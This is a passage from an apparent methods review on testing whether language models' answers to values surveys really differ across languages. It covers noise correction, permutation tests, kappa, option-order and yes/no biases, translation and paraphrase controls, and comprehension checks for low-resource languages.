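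The correction assumes that the noise in each language is random and unrelated to the model's underlying positions or to the noise in the other language. The reliabilities must also be for the same scores that were correlated. If 0.50 is the reliability of single answers but the researcher correlated averages of three, using 0.50 makes the correction too strong. Averages of three such answers have a reliability of 0.75, which gives a corrected correlation of 0.71.

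The correction is also too large if the repeats varied more than the main survey did, for instance because they used several wordings. If this lowered the estimated reliability from 0.50 to 0.35, the "corrected" correlation would be 1.04, which is impossible. Another problem arises if the model makes the same errors in both languages, for example by tending to choose later options. These shared errors can raise the observed correlation, and the correction then raises it further.

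Even a corrected correlation of 1 does not mean that the answers are the same, because a model that rates every action two points lower in one language than in another still ranks the actions in the same order.

Noise weakens correlations with human data in the same way, which matters for the results of *Multilingual != Multicultural*. This study is about values, but its languages (English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese) are not low-resource by the 0.1% cutoff. The team asked models from OpenAI and Google's Gemma family to imagine surveying a group of people on a topic. A second model labelled each imagined reply as for or against, and the team correlated the shares in favour with those in the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. They also measured self-consistency, the correlation between the shares from repeated responses on the same topics. The models were less self-consistent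 than resampled human data, which scored 0.66 to 0.84, and the gap was larger outside English.

In the first version of the study, self-consistency predicted the match with human values better than language ability did. Its regression coefficient was 0.62, while the coefficients for language ability in OpenAI's models ran from −0.19 in Dutch to 0.11 in English. Some of this would follow from the fact that noise in a model's answers lowers the observed correlation. Suppose two models' underlying positions both correlate at 0.50 with a population's, and the human averages contain almost no noise. The observed correlation would be 0.32 for a model with a reliability of 0.40 and 0.45 for one with a reliability of 0.80, so the more consistent model would seem better aligned even though its underlying positions are no closer to people's.

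The published version of *Multilingual != Multicultural* adds a third family of models and drops the claim about self-consistency from its abstract. Its regression controls for self-consistency, so that lower noise is not mistaken for better alignment. It also adjusts the measure for errors by the labelling model, another use of the correction for unreliability.

The repeats in this study also varied the prompt, so its self-consistency measure combines sampling noise with wording sensitivity and is not a pure test-retest measure. Small imagined samples add further noise. If half of a population favours something, the share in favour among ten people drawn at random has a standard deviation of 0.16.

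### Comparing whole distributions

A model's answers in two languages can have the same average but very different distributions. For example, the model might always answer 5 in one language and split evenly between 1 and 9 in the other. Researchers detect this by comparing the distributions directly. One simple distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between each option's share of answers in the two languages. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

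Two samples from the same distribution almost never have a distance of zero. Suppose a model is equally likely to pick each of four options in both languages, and a researcher draws ten answers in each language. The chance of a distance of zero is about 1%. The average distance is about 0.3, so a distance of 0.3 would be no evidence of a language shift.

A permutation test takes this into account. The researcher pools the answers from both languages, reassigns the language labels at random while keeping the sample sizes, and computes the distance again. After K shuffles, of which k gave a distance at least as large as the real one,

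p = (k + 1) / (K + 1)

A small p means that random labels rarely produce a distance this large. With very few answers, the researcher can list every possible split instead of using random ones. Suppose a model answers 8, 8, 8 in English and 5, 5, 5 in Hausa. The six answers can be split into two labelled groups of three in 20 ways, two of which separate the 8s from the 5s, so p is 2/20, or 0.10. With three answers per language, a single item can therefore never reach the usual threshold of 0.05, even if the answers don't overlap at all. With five answers per language, complete separation gives a p of 2/252, or about 0.008.

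Measures of similarity need the same kind of comparison. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė measured how well the grouping of items in the models' answers matched the grouping in people's answers, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The models averaged 0.86 on the engagement items, but shuffling the item labels still gave 0.76. Ten of the 37 models did not do significantly better than shuffled labels.

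The researcher may shuffle only answers that are independent of each other. If a model answers a whole questionnaire in one call, its answers may influence one another, so they must all share the same language label after shuffling. Lin warns that treating dependent answers as independent makes results look more significant than they are. Even if the languages do not differ at all, about five in 100 items will have a p-value below 0.05 by chance. The test reacts to any difference between the distributions, so a model that holds the same view in both languages but guesses more in one will also produce a small p-value.

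### Averaging away gaps in factual answers

Models often answer a factual question correctly in one language and wrongly in another. Piratla and colleagues considered two explanations. The model may be unable to retrieve the knowledge in the second language, so its responses centre on a wrong answer. Or it may retrieve the same answer with less confidence, so its responses scatter around the right one.

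Researchers tested five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, collecting ten answers per question. One set of questions came from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of 12 languages. The other set covered five major European languages and mixed languages within multiple-choice questions. As the researchers averaged more answers, the differences between languages shrank. They estimate that random variation between answers explains the differences for about 90% of the questions in the first set and 95% in the second.

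The shrinking gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because the formula for squared gaps shows that averaging brings two languages closer whether or not there is a true gap between them. The gap that remains after ten draws is what matters. For the Wikipedia questions, the team compared this remaining gap with the distance between correct answers in different languages, which is not zero because the texts differ. On 90% of these questions, the remaining gap was no larger than could be expected from correct answers.

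The evidence for low-resource languages is limited. In one analysis, the team counted Hebrew and Indonesian as low-resource, based on how many Wikipedia pages each has. In another, they added Hindi, Portuguese, Japanese and Korean, although the last three are well above the 0.1% cutoff. They report that the pattern held in both groupings.

The team also tested a related method, showing models the question together with five translations, but the results were more mixed. All six models tested transferred more knowledge from English and Chinese to Hebrew and Indonesian, but four of the six did worse between Hebrew and Indonesian, where GPT-5's score fell from 46.6 to 31.0. Piratla and colleagues limit their conclusions to languages with enough training data.

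Their result also doesn't carry over directly to values surveys, even in well-resourced languages. They count an error as unbiased if the most likely answer is the same in both languages and only the probabilities are flatter in one, but on a rating scale, flatter probabilities change the average. Suppose a model answering on a scale from 1 to 10 gives 8 a probability of 80% in English and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine numbers, for an average of 7.4. If the differences between the internal scores behind these probabilities are half as large in a second language, the probability of an 8 falls to 40% and the average to 6.3.

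A majority vote over many draws would return 8 in both languages and remove the gap, but the means would stay 1.1 points apart however many draws the researcher took. The vote also discards the scatter in the answers. That scatter is just error when the question is factual, but in a values survey it may reflect real disagreement that the researcher wants to measure.

### Agreement between languages and within them

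For answers in categories, researchers often use kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen, 2026) uses a version of kappa to compare one answer per question from each of eight languages. The questions are about everyday culture, such as the most popular sport, rather than values. All mention of a country has been removed from them, and they have no single correct answer. This version of kappa counts an unusable answer as a disagreement, because leaving such answers out would make a model that often fails to answer look more consistent.

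They split the languages at roughly a 1% share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web text. English, Chinese and Spanish formed the higher-resource group, and Indonesian, Persian, Korean, Arabic and Greek the lower-resource group. None of the eight is low-resource by the 0.1% cutoff. Kappa dropped from 0.46 in the higher-resource group to 0.27 in the lower-resource group for Qwen2.5-3B, from 0.47 to 0.39 for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 0.63 to 0.57 for Gemma-2-27B. Agreement also fell as the team added languages one at a time from best-resourced to least, and rose when they reversed the order. The trend was clearest for Qwen, the smallest of the three models.

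Resck and colleagues treat this as an association, since the languages also differ in script, family, region and quality of translation. Noise is another possible explanation. Suppose that on each question a model picks one of four options 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, with the same probabilities in every language. Two answers to the same question then agree 52% of the time (0.49 + 3 × 0.01). If each option is the most likely answer to a quarter of the questions, chance agreement is 25% and kappa is 0.36. So even when language has no effect, kappa is only 0.05 higher than the 0.31 Qwen reached across all eight languages.

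The missing baseline is agreement within a language. To measure it, a researcher can ask every question twice in each language and compute kappa between the two runs, then check whether agreement between languages is lower. The published version of *Multilingual != Multicultural* made a similar comparison with its own consistency measure and found significantly lower consistency between languages than within them. The language therefore did affect the answers about values, at least in the four well-resourced languages it tested. If agreement within low-resource languages is as poor as agreement between them, noise alone can explain the differences between languages.

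Training can also produce high agreement between languages. Resck and colleagues, whose main aim was to make models more consistent, trained them towards the most common answer across languages. This raised kappa by 0.07 to 0.10 across the eight languages. But when the prompt assigned Llama a nationality, the trained version gave an answer that fitted that nationality 43.1% of the time, down from 49.9% before the training.

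### Mistakes that repeat

A model can answer consistently and still be wrong. In the Lithuanian audit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had one of the highest ICCs but the lowest overall similarity to the human data of all 37 models. Piratla and colleagues examined a few of the factual questions on which a gap remained after averaging and found translation errors. A Chinese version had turned the festival "Rock Basement" into "Rock Cellar", and because every repeat used the wrong name, averaging did not correct the resulting wrong answers. The team confirmed the cause by putting the original name back into the question.

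A model's misunderstanding can also repeat on every run. Suppose that on every run a model rates divorce at 6 in English, but takes the Amharic word for divorce to mean marriage and rates it at 9. The variance is zero in both languages, so there is no noise to subtract from the three-point gap. With five draws in each language, the permutation test gives a p-value of 0.008. A different Amharic wording might reveal the mistake, but more draws with the same prompt would only make the gap look more certain.

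## Changing the wording, translation and answer format

Repeating a prompt won't reveal an error that occurs every time, so researchers also rephrase the question, get another translation or reorder the options, none of which should affect the answer. A difference in answers between languages is evidence about values only if it is larger than the differences caused by rewording the question within one language and persists with a second, independent translation.

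Suppose a model rates divorce at 6.0, 6.8 and 5.6 under three English wordings. These ratings differ from one another by 0.8 points on average, which serves as the same-language control. The model's Hausa rating is 4.6, about 1.5 points below the English average, and this shift is nearly twice the control. A second translator, who hasn't seen the first translation, then chooses a different word for "justifiable", and the rating rises to 6.2. The shift probably came from the first translation, since it disappeared with the second. If the rating had stayed near 4.6, the translation would be a less likely cause, although the model could still have misinterpreted both versions.

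The researcher also needs several wordings in Hausa. If the model's answers differed by two points between Hausa wordings, a gap of 1.5 points from English would be weak evidence of a value difference, even if the English answers were stable.

### How reversals expose answering habits

Take the statement "Divorce can be justified", with "A. Agree" above "B. Disagree". A model that answers "agree" may hold that view, but it may also prefer the first option, the letter A, or agreeing in general. Three changes to the item separate these explanations:

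- Reversing the options puts "A. Disagree" above "B. Agree".
- Reversing the statement turns it into "Divorce can never be justified".
- Swapping the letters keeps "Agree" on top but labels it B.

| What drives the answer | Original item | Options reversed | Statement reversed | Letters swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view that divorce can be justified | Agree | Agree | Disagree | Agree |
| A preference for the first option | Agree | Disagree | Agree | Agree |
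| A preference for the letter A | Agree | Disagree | Agree | Disagree |
| A habit of agreeing | Agree | Agree | Agree | Agree |

Real models mix these influences. Suppose a model answers "yes" 80% of the time when asked if it approves of an action, and "no" 40% of the time when asked if it opposes it. "Yes" to the first question and "no" to the second both favour the action, so the average of the two percentages, 60%, estimates the model's view. Half the difference between them, 20 percentage points, estimates its pull towards "yes".

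A single reversal can't show whether the model prefers the word "yes" or the place where it appears. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated the two by asking about approval and opposition with "yes" listed first and again with "no" listed first. Let *d* be how much more often a model endorses an action when "yes" is the endorsing answer than when "no" is. Then

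word pull = (*d* with "yes" first + *d* with "no" first) / 2

position pull = (*d* with "yes" first − *d* with "no" first) / 2

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, *d* was −0.91 with "yes" first, on a scale from −1 to 1. The word pull was −0.70 and the position pull was −0.21, which implies a *d* of −0.49 with "no" first. The model therefore had a strong bias toward the word "no" and a weaker one toward whichever option came last.

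Some models favour an affirmative verdict even without the word "yes". GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had a word pull of only −0.03. But it still favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42 when the letters A and B stood for the two verdicts, even though Huang had balanced the letters and their order. A researcher who had only reversed yes/no questions would have considered this model nearly free of bias. Huang asked about 20 moral dilemmas, all in English, so the figures don't show how strong these biases are in other languages.

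Averaging over reversals removes the direction of a habit but still pulls the average toward the middle of the scale. If a position habit determines 40% of the answers, the balanced average moves 40% of the way to the middle, just as it would if the model guessed 40% of the time. A stronger habit in one language can therefore still make answers differ between languages after balancing, so researchers need to report the habit's strength in each language.

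### Format changes and differences between countries

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) compared the effect of format with the differences between countries. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large in English on 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They set the temperature to 0 and averaged three runs.

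One test reversed the order of the four options. Another required the model to answer with the text of an option instead of its number. All five models' answers changed significantly. The changes often exceeded the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

That standard deviation is small, about a third of the distance between neighbouring options on a four-point scale. It describes the spread across all 15 countries, and two countries may differ by much more. However, the team multiplied each format's mean by that format's share of the answers before subtracting. If both formats produced the same number of answers, this halves the difference between the means, so the comparison understates the effect of format.

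Khan and colleagues also had the models judge cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express contrasting cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Requiring the models to give reasons before the rating changed the results significantly on three of six cultural dimensions. Changing the models' role, for example from hiring manager to career coach, also changed the results significantly on three dimensions.

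The answer options can even create a preference. Mazeika and colleagues concluded from forced choices that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries with a neutral option, and GPT-4o chose "no preference" for every pair. When they removed the neutral option, a ranking of countries appeared. The neutral answers don't prove that the model has no preference, since a habit of choosing the midpoint would produce the same answers. But if only one language version of a questionnaire offers a neutral option, the model could appear to have strong views only in the other language.

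### Position bias outside English

Khan and colleagues did not compare languages, but other evidence suggests that position bias can be stronger outside English. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on multiple-choice knowledge questions in English, Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish. The researchers moved the correct answer from A to B, C and D in turn and measured how much accuracy changed. A model without position bias would score the same each time. The table gives the difference in accuracy between the best and worst positions, in percentage points, when the models reasoned briefly before answering.

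| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |

Some of the smaller differences may be noise. The English test had about 14,000 questions and the others 1,425 each, and the gap between the best and worst of four scores tends to be wider in a small sample. But noise can't plausibly explain a gap of 20 points or more. The bias also isn't consistently larger in languages with less text, since GPT-5.2's was largest in Chinese and Qwen3-235B's was smallest in Arabic.

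Larger models were generally less biased by option position, and DeepSeek-V3.2 became less biased when it reasoned at length. None of the five languages is low-resource by the 0.1% cutoff. The questions also had correct answers, and position may matter more on values items, which have none. If GPT-5.2 were as biased on values items in Chinese as it was on these questions, a fixed option order alone could make its survey answers differ between languages.

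### Every option order in eight languages

Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, removed this problem by testing every possible order. They used 24 items from the European Values Study, a survey similar to the World Values Survey, in its official human translations into Czech, English, French, German, Norwegian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. None of these languages is low-resource by the same cutoff. Each item had five options and therefore 120 possible orders. With eight languages, letters or numbers as labels, and three prompt endings, this made 5,760 prompts per item. They read each answer from the model's probabilities, so there was no sampling noise.

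The team first tried ten of the items on more than thirty models. Only seven models gave their most common answer to more than 40% of an item's prompts on average, compared with the 20% expected from choosing at random. The most consistent, Llama-3.1-70B, reached 59% over all 24 items, or 77% when the team merged "strongly agree" with "agree" and "strongly disagree" with "disagree".

Labat and colleagues compared the influence of language and order by calculating mutual information, which measures how much knowing the language or the order reduces uncertainty about an answer. With three answer categories, the maximum uncertainty is 1.58 bits. Knowing the language removed 0.19 to 0.35 bits on average, depending on the model, and knowing the order removed 0.21 to 0.26.

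The team concluded that language was more informative than order for all seven models. This depends on a normalisation that divides by a larger number when there are more categories, which reduced the figure for order more because there were 120 orders and only eight languages. Without the normalisation, order was more informative for four of the seven models. Changing the language therefore had about as large an effect as changing the order, which should not matter.

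Every order of the options appeared in every language, so a preference for the first option couldn't favour any particular answer. But a stronger preference in one language would spread the answers there more evenly, which would also make language informative about the answer. The most common answer in each language is a better guide because a more even spread usually leaves it unchanged. For some items, the direction of this answer changed with the language. When asked if people need a job to develop their talents, Qwen2.5-72B most often agreed in three languages, chose the neutral option in four and disagreed in one.

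These changes were largest for items about work and family, such as whether having children is a duty to society. Language made little difference for items about favouring men for jobs, taxes to prevent pollution, or same-sex parents. Labat and colleagues suggest that safety training may have given models firm answers on discrimination and the environment. Another possibility is that models are close to undecided on the work and family items, so even a small difference in translation can change the answer.

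The study used one translation per language and no paraphrases, so it can't separate the effects of wording from real value differences. For example, the word for "duty" may sound stronger in Czech than in Portuguese, and reordering the answer options would not remove that difference.

### Independent translations of a political test

Levy Yeyati and colleagues varied the translation as well as the wording. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large the Political Compass, a test of 62 statements. It places respondents on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian, each running from −10 to 10. The team used the official English, Spanish and French versions, sent each statement separately and repeated the test four times at a temperature of 0.5.

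GPT-3.5 shifted the most, from −5.65 on the economic axis in English to −0.87 in French. The models did not all shift in the same direction. In Spanish, GPT-3.5 scored further to the economic right than it did in English, while Mistral Large scored further to the left. The team resampled the statements to check whether a shift depended on a few of them. Every shift that passed this check at the 95% level was more than twice its standard deviation across the four runs, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain these shifts.

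Of the ten pairs formed by the five models, four or five reversed order between English and either Spanish or French, depending on the axis. Two unrelated rankings would differ on five pairs on average, so a model's English rank was a very poor predictor of its rank in the other languages. Some of these reversals mean little, though, because the three OpenAI models were within 0.07 points of each other on the English economic axis and a tiny change could reorder them.

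The team then translated the English test again with DeepL, a machine translation service. This changed 55 of the 62 Spanish statements. They also paraphrased the test in all three languages by translating it into German and back. The table shows some of the shifts under each version.

| Model and axis | Comparison | Official versions | New translations | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, economic | French minus English | 4.78 | 5.63 | 2.59 |
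| GPT-3.5, economic | Spanish minus English | 2.13 | 2.66 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.2, economic | Spanish minus French | 1.63 | 1.88 | 2.03 |
| Mistral Large, social | French minus English | −2.04 | −2.27 | −1.67 |
| Qwen-2.5, economic | Spanish minus French | −0.31 | 1.06 | −0.97 |

Thirteen shifts passed the resampling check with the official versions. Twelve of them passed again with the new translations and kept the same sign, and 11 passed with the paraphrases. Ten of the 30 comparisons passed under all three versions. The others were too small to pass or changed with the wording.

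Paraphrasing the English test moved four of the five models 0.9 to 2.5 points to the right on the economic axis. With the official versions, nine of the ten economic shifts from English were at most 2.1 points, so rewording the English test alone could produce shifts of that size. Only GPT-3.5's French shift was clearly larger. The comparison is approximate because the team collected the paraphrased answers in separate sessions.

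With the paraphrases, four models scored significantly further left in Spanish than in English, while only Mistral Large had done so with the official versions. Rewording can change the gap between two languages by moving the scores in either one, and much of the change here probably comes from the English scores moving to the right rather than from a new effect of Spanish.

Translation errors were not the main cause of the Spanish shifts. Before looking at any answers, the team flagged ten statements whose meaning differed between the official English and Spanish versions. Leaving these out did not change the sign of any shift that had passed the resampling check.

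The choice of test mattered more. On a second political test, from IDRlabs, GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large all scored further left economically in Spanish than in English, while GPT-3.5 no longer shifted right. Only Mistral Large shifted left on both tests. Both tests therefore showed differences between languages, but which models shifted, and in which direction, depended on the questions.

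According to Levy Yeyati and colleagues, Weeber and colleagues (2026) gave models 239 statements from voting advice websites in German, English, French, Spanish and Italian, and found significant differences between languages on only a few issues. But they had first screened 15 models for robustness and kept six. Excluding the unstable models may have removed many of the differences.

### How one judgment can produce a different "yes"

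The way a researcher reads an answer can create an apparent shift even when the model's judgment stays the same. Suppose a model disapproves of what someone did, and the question is "Do you not agree with what he did?" The model can express the same judgment by answering "No, I don't agree" or "Yes, that's right, I don't agree." English speakers use both, while in Japanese the word for "yes" normally confirms the negative. German and French each have a separate word, *doch* and *si*, for contradicting a negative question.

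To measure how much this matters, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026, *Same Judgment, Different Yes*) collected 1.1 million replies from eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 sol, about the actions in up to 105 short stories. They wrote the questions separately in English, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and French instead of translating them. Again, none of these languages is low-resource by the 0.1% cutoff.

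They scored each reply in two ways. A fixed rule counted "yes" as agreement with the term in the question, such as "wrong", and "no" as agreement with its opposite. Another model judged the meaning of the whole sentence. Across the stories, the correlation between the two scores was 0.99 for plain questions, such as "Was what Finn did wrong?", and 0.67 for negative ones, such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?"

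The sentences themselves hardly differed from those the model wrote when it could answer freely, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.94. The opening word conflicted with the rest of the sentence in 31.3% of replies to negative questions, compared with 3.3% of replies to plain questions. Stronger models checked a sample of the conflicts from negative questions, and their judgments matched the reading of the sentence in 93% to 96% of cases.

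The size of the resulting error depends on how often "yes" affirms the term in the question. Let *m* be that share, and let *w* be the share of replies whose sentences call the action wrong. If *m* is the same for both judgments, the share that the fixed rule counts as "wrong" is

*m* × *w* + (1 − *m*) × (1 − *w*)

For questions like "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?", *m* averaged 0.97 in English and 0.21 in Chinese. If a model calls an action wrong in 90% of its sentences in both languages, the rule gives 88% in English and 27% in Chinese, so the model would look far more lenient in Chinese even though its judgment is the same in both.

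Wording can have the same effect within a language. In English, *m* was 0.99 for "Don't you think …?" but 0.22 for "Do you not agree …?" or "Do you not oppose …?" Changing the English construction therefore changed the meaning of "yes" about as much as switching from English to Chinese did. Few items in the World Values Survey are negative yes/no questions, but a translator may turn a plain question into a negative one where that sounds more natural.

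Plain questions had a smaller problem. Every model favoured "no" in every language, so the share of replies calling an action wrong was about 22 percentage points lower on average when models were asked whether it was "wrong" than when they were asked whether it was "right". This bias varied with the combination of model and language, so a researcher can't measure it in English and subtract the same amount in other languages.

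Huang and colleagues recommend either reading the whole sentence or using letters for complete statements and balancing both the order and the wording. Only 85% of free-sentence answers gave a clear judgment, compared with 99% of letter answers. If a model hedges more in one language, leaving out the unclear replies could itself create a shift.

### Whether a new language matters more than a new wording

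The same data include a same-language control for moral judgments. For each story, the score is the share of clear replies that make a particular judgment. When models answered with a letter, a model's scores differed by 0.10 on average between two languages. Changing the form of the question within one language, for example from "wrong?" to "wrong or right?", typically changed the scores by 0.06 to 0.07. When models answered in free sentences, the differences were 0.07 between languages and 0.04 to 0.05 between forms of the question.

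Language therefore had a somewhat larger effect than the form of the question. But changing the answer format from free sentences to letters typically changed the scores by 0.10, as much as changing the language did. These are averages over many stories, so changing the language may affect individual stories much more.

Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, but with reasoning problems instead of values. They compared the steps models wrote when solving the same problem in Arabic, English, Spanish, Hindi, Russian, Vietnamese and Chinese. Their score, from 0 to 1, measures how well the content of the steps in two solutions matches. They used only solutions with correct answers, so the differences were in how the models reached those answers.

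As a control, the team paraphrased about 100 English questions from each of three sets and gave them to GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.2. In 272 of the 337 cases that remained after filtering, the solutions to the two English wordings matched each other better than the English solution matched those in the other languages. The average difference was 0.09. The scoring method gave same-language pairs higher scores, but by at most 0.024, which is too little to explain the result.

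This is good evidence that changing the language can have a larger effect than changing the wording. The evidence includes Hindi, which is low-resource by the 0.1% cutoff, but the published control averages Hindi with five better-resourced languages. Sun and colleagues used only one paraphrase per question and did not repeat identical prompts, so they could not separate wording sensitivity from sampling noise. Reasoning steps can also differ without changing the answer, which is all that a values survey records.

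### Paraphrases are not exact equivalents either

One objection to this control is that two wordings rarely mean exactly the same thing. If a paraphrase changes "duty" to "responsibility" and a model then agrees more strongly, it may be responding to the difference in meaning. Counting that shift as wording sensitivity would set the threshold for real divergence too high, and researchers would dismiss genuine cases. The Political Compass paraphrases are open to this objection because machine translation through German can change a statement's meaning.

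But translation changes the meaning in the same ways, and translators usually have fewer words to choose from. If a careful English paraphrase can move an answer by a point, a one-point shift after translation is not evidence of different values. The objection therefore weakens the case for a language shift at least as much as the control.

A paraphrase can also be too close to the original. Translation into German and back left nine of the 62 English statements unchanged, including two that contributed most to the Spanish shifts on the social axis. Unchanged statements make the model look less sensitive to wording than it is. Using several paraphrases helps with both problems, especially if native speakers who haven't seen the model's answers reject those that change the meaning.

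Researchers can also give both wordings to people. If people answer them differently too, the meaning has probably changed, and the pair is a poor control. If only the model's answers change, the model is sensitive to something that doesn't matter to human readers. None of the studies in this section ran this test.

### What is missing for low-resource languages

| Study | Languages | What the researchers changed | Low-resource languages by the 0.1% cutoff |
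|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | English | Option order, answer format, neutral option | None |
| Huang | English | Question direction, option order, labels | None |
| Labat and colleagues | Czech, English, French, German, Norwegian, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish | Option order, labels, end of the prompt | None |
| Levy Yeyati and colleagues | English, Spanish, French | Translation, wording, choice of test | None |
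| Huang and colleagues | English, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean, French | Question form, wording, answer format | None |
| Li and colleagues | English, Chinese, Arabic, Japanese, Spanish | Position of the correct answer | None |
| Sun and colleagues | Arabic, English, Spanish, Hindi, Russian, Vietnamese, Chinese | Wording, in English only | Hindi, on reasoning problems |

None of these teams combined values questions with controlled rewording in a low-resource language. Researchers have run political tests in more languages, but with weaker controls. Levy Yeyati and colleagues describe a study by Helwe and colleagues (2025) that covered 33 official languages of the 50 most populous countries, but only in machine translation. Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) used official translations in 14 languages, including Slovenian and Persian, and tried 11 versions of the surrounding instructions,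 but did not reword the political statements.

The methods may also work less well in these languages. Paraphrasing by machine, as Levy Yeyati and colleagues did, requires a system that translates well in both directions. In Hausa or Shona, translating a question out of the language and back could add errors, and the control would then measure translation quality instead of the model's sensitivity to wording. Two machine translations may not be independent if both systems learned from the same small body of text and make the same mistakes.

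Checking translations takes work even in well-resourced languages. Huang and colleagues used two translation services and two language models to translate their stories. Automatic checks flagged 184 of the translations, and the team excluded 71 after reading them. Native speakers reviewed the materials in English, Chinese, German and Japanese, but not in Korean or French. For a language like Tajik, a research team would need at least two translators working separately and other native speakers to compare their versions.

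Reversing the options and swapping the letters take much less work because the words stay the same. Researchers could add both tests to the existing official questionnaires in Amharic, Hausa, Shona and Burmese without a new translation. If the answers followed the position or the letter, researchers could not interpret the language shift as a difference in values. If they didn't, researchers would still need to test the wording and the translation.

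## Checking whether the model understood the question

If a model's answers in Amharic stay the same when a researcher reverses the options and rewords the items, the answers probably depend on the question. But the model may still misread the question in a way no Amharic speaker would. Researchers can test for this with comprehension checks, which are questions with known answers. The share the model gets right also helps them estimate how often it guesses, and so how much guessing alone could make its answers differ between languages.

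### Five kinds of check

| Check | Example | What a failure reveals | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey item with an obvious answer | "It is better to do good than to do bad" | The model ignores the content or reads the scale backwards | Trouble with harder words |
| Factual question in the same format | "How large is an elephant, from 1 (very small) to 10 (very large)?" | The model can't use the scale in this language | Misunderstood value words |
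| Restating the item in English | The model translates the item | A misread word, such as "divorce" taken for "marriage" | Knowledge that the model has but doesn't use when answering |
| Matching the item to its paraphrase | The model picks the sentence with the same meaning from four | Missed negations and confused words | Right choices that rest on shared words |
| Scrambled item | The main words of the item become invented ones | The model's answer when there is nothing to understand | Whether the model understood the real item |

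The English restatement should be in a separate conversation, because a model that has just translated an item may then answer the English version instead of the original. In a matching task, the wrong sentences should share more words with the item than the right one does. For "Divorce can be justified", a wrong option could be "Divorce can never be justified" and the right one could be "Ending a marriage is sometimes acceptable".

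Shuffling the words may not be enough to scramble an item, since a model can often work out the original sentence. Invented words are safer. If a model rates both divorce and an invented action at 5 in Shona, there is no evidence that the word for divorce affected the answer. Researchers should also record when a model responds that one of these items makes no sense, because this suggests that it can read the language.

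### From accuracy to a guessing share

Suppose a model understands some of the checks and gets all of those right. On the rest, a share *g*, it picks one of *k* options at random and is right once in *k* times. Its accuracy *a* is then

*a* = (1 − *g*) + *g* / *k*

Solving for the guessing share gives

*g* = (1 − *a*) × *k* / (*k* − 1)

If a model answers 70% of four-option check questions correctly, the estimated guessing share is 0.30 × 4/3, or 40%, the same share assumed in the earlier divorce example. A precise estimate requires many questions. An accuracy of 70% on 20 questions is compatible with guessing shares from about 13% to 67%. With 500 questions, the range narrows to about 35% to 45%.

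In *Uhura*, Bayes, Azime and colleagues (2024) provide school science questions for ages 8 to 13 that professional translators put into Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu. They call these languages low-resource because each makes up 0.01% or less of the text in common training collections. Random guessing would get about 25% of the questions right. The table gives the accuracy of three OpenAI models and the guessing share calculated with the formula.

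| Model | English | Swahili | Hausa | Amharic | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94.9%, so 7% | 83.1%, so 23% | 24.6%, so 101% | 44.8%, so 74% | 27.9%, so 96% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9%, so 7% | 87.3%, so 17% | 75.5%, so 33% | 72.7%, so 36% | 66.5%, so 45% |
| o1-preview | 99.5%, so 1% | 96.4%, so 5% | 90.8%, so 12% | 89.0%, so 15% | 89.4%, so 14% |

The impossible 101% comes from an accuracy just below chance, which sampling noise can explain. All three models are old, and the rapid improvement from GPT-4 to o1-preview means that these figures are not a reliable guide to current models. They are still relevant here because GPT-4o is one of the two models that Kazemi and colleagues surveyed in Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. If it also guessed on a third of the values items in Hausa, its mean on an item could fall from 8.0 in English to about 7.2 in Hausa without any change in values.

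Some wrong answers come from not knowing the science. If a model knows the same facts in both languages, the English score can correct for this:

share understood = (*a* − 1/*k*) / (English accuracy − 1/*k*)

For GPT-4o in Hausa, this is 0.505 / 0.699, or 72%, which lowers the guessing share from 33% to 28%.

### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that a model that doesn't understand a four-option question is right 25% of the time. If the real rate is *h*, the guessing share is (1 − *a*) / (1 − *h*). The same 70% accuracy can then mean quite different things:

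| What the model does when it doesn't understand | Rate of right answers (*h*) | Share not understood |
|---|---|---|
| Misreads the question in a way that always leads to a wrong answer | 0% | 30% |
| Picks any option at random | 25% | 40% |
| Rules out two wrong options and guesses between the other two | 50% | 60% |

A model may also always pick the first option when it is lost. If the right answer appears equally often in each position, the model is still right a quarter of the time and the estimate holds. But its answers to the survey will not average 5.5, as random ones would. Here scrambled items help, since their average *d* shows where the answers go when there is nothing to understand. The expected mean is then

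(1 − *g*) × *v* + *g* × *d*

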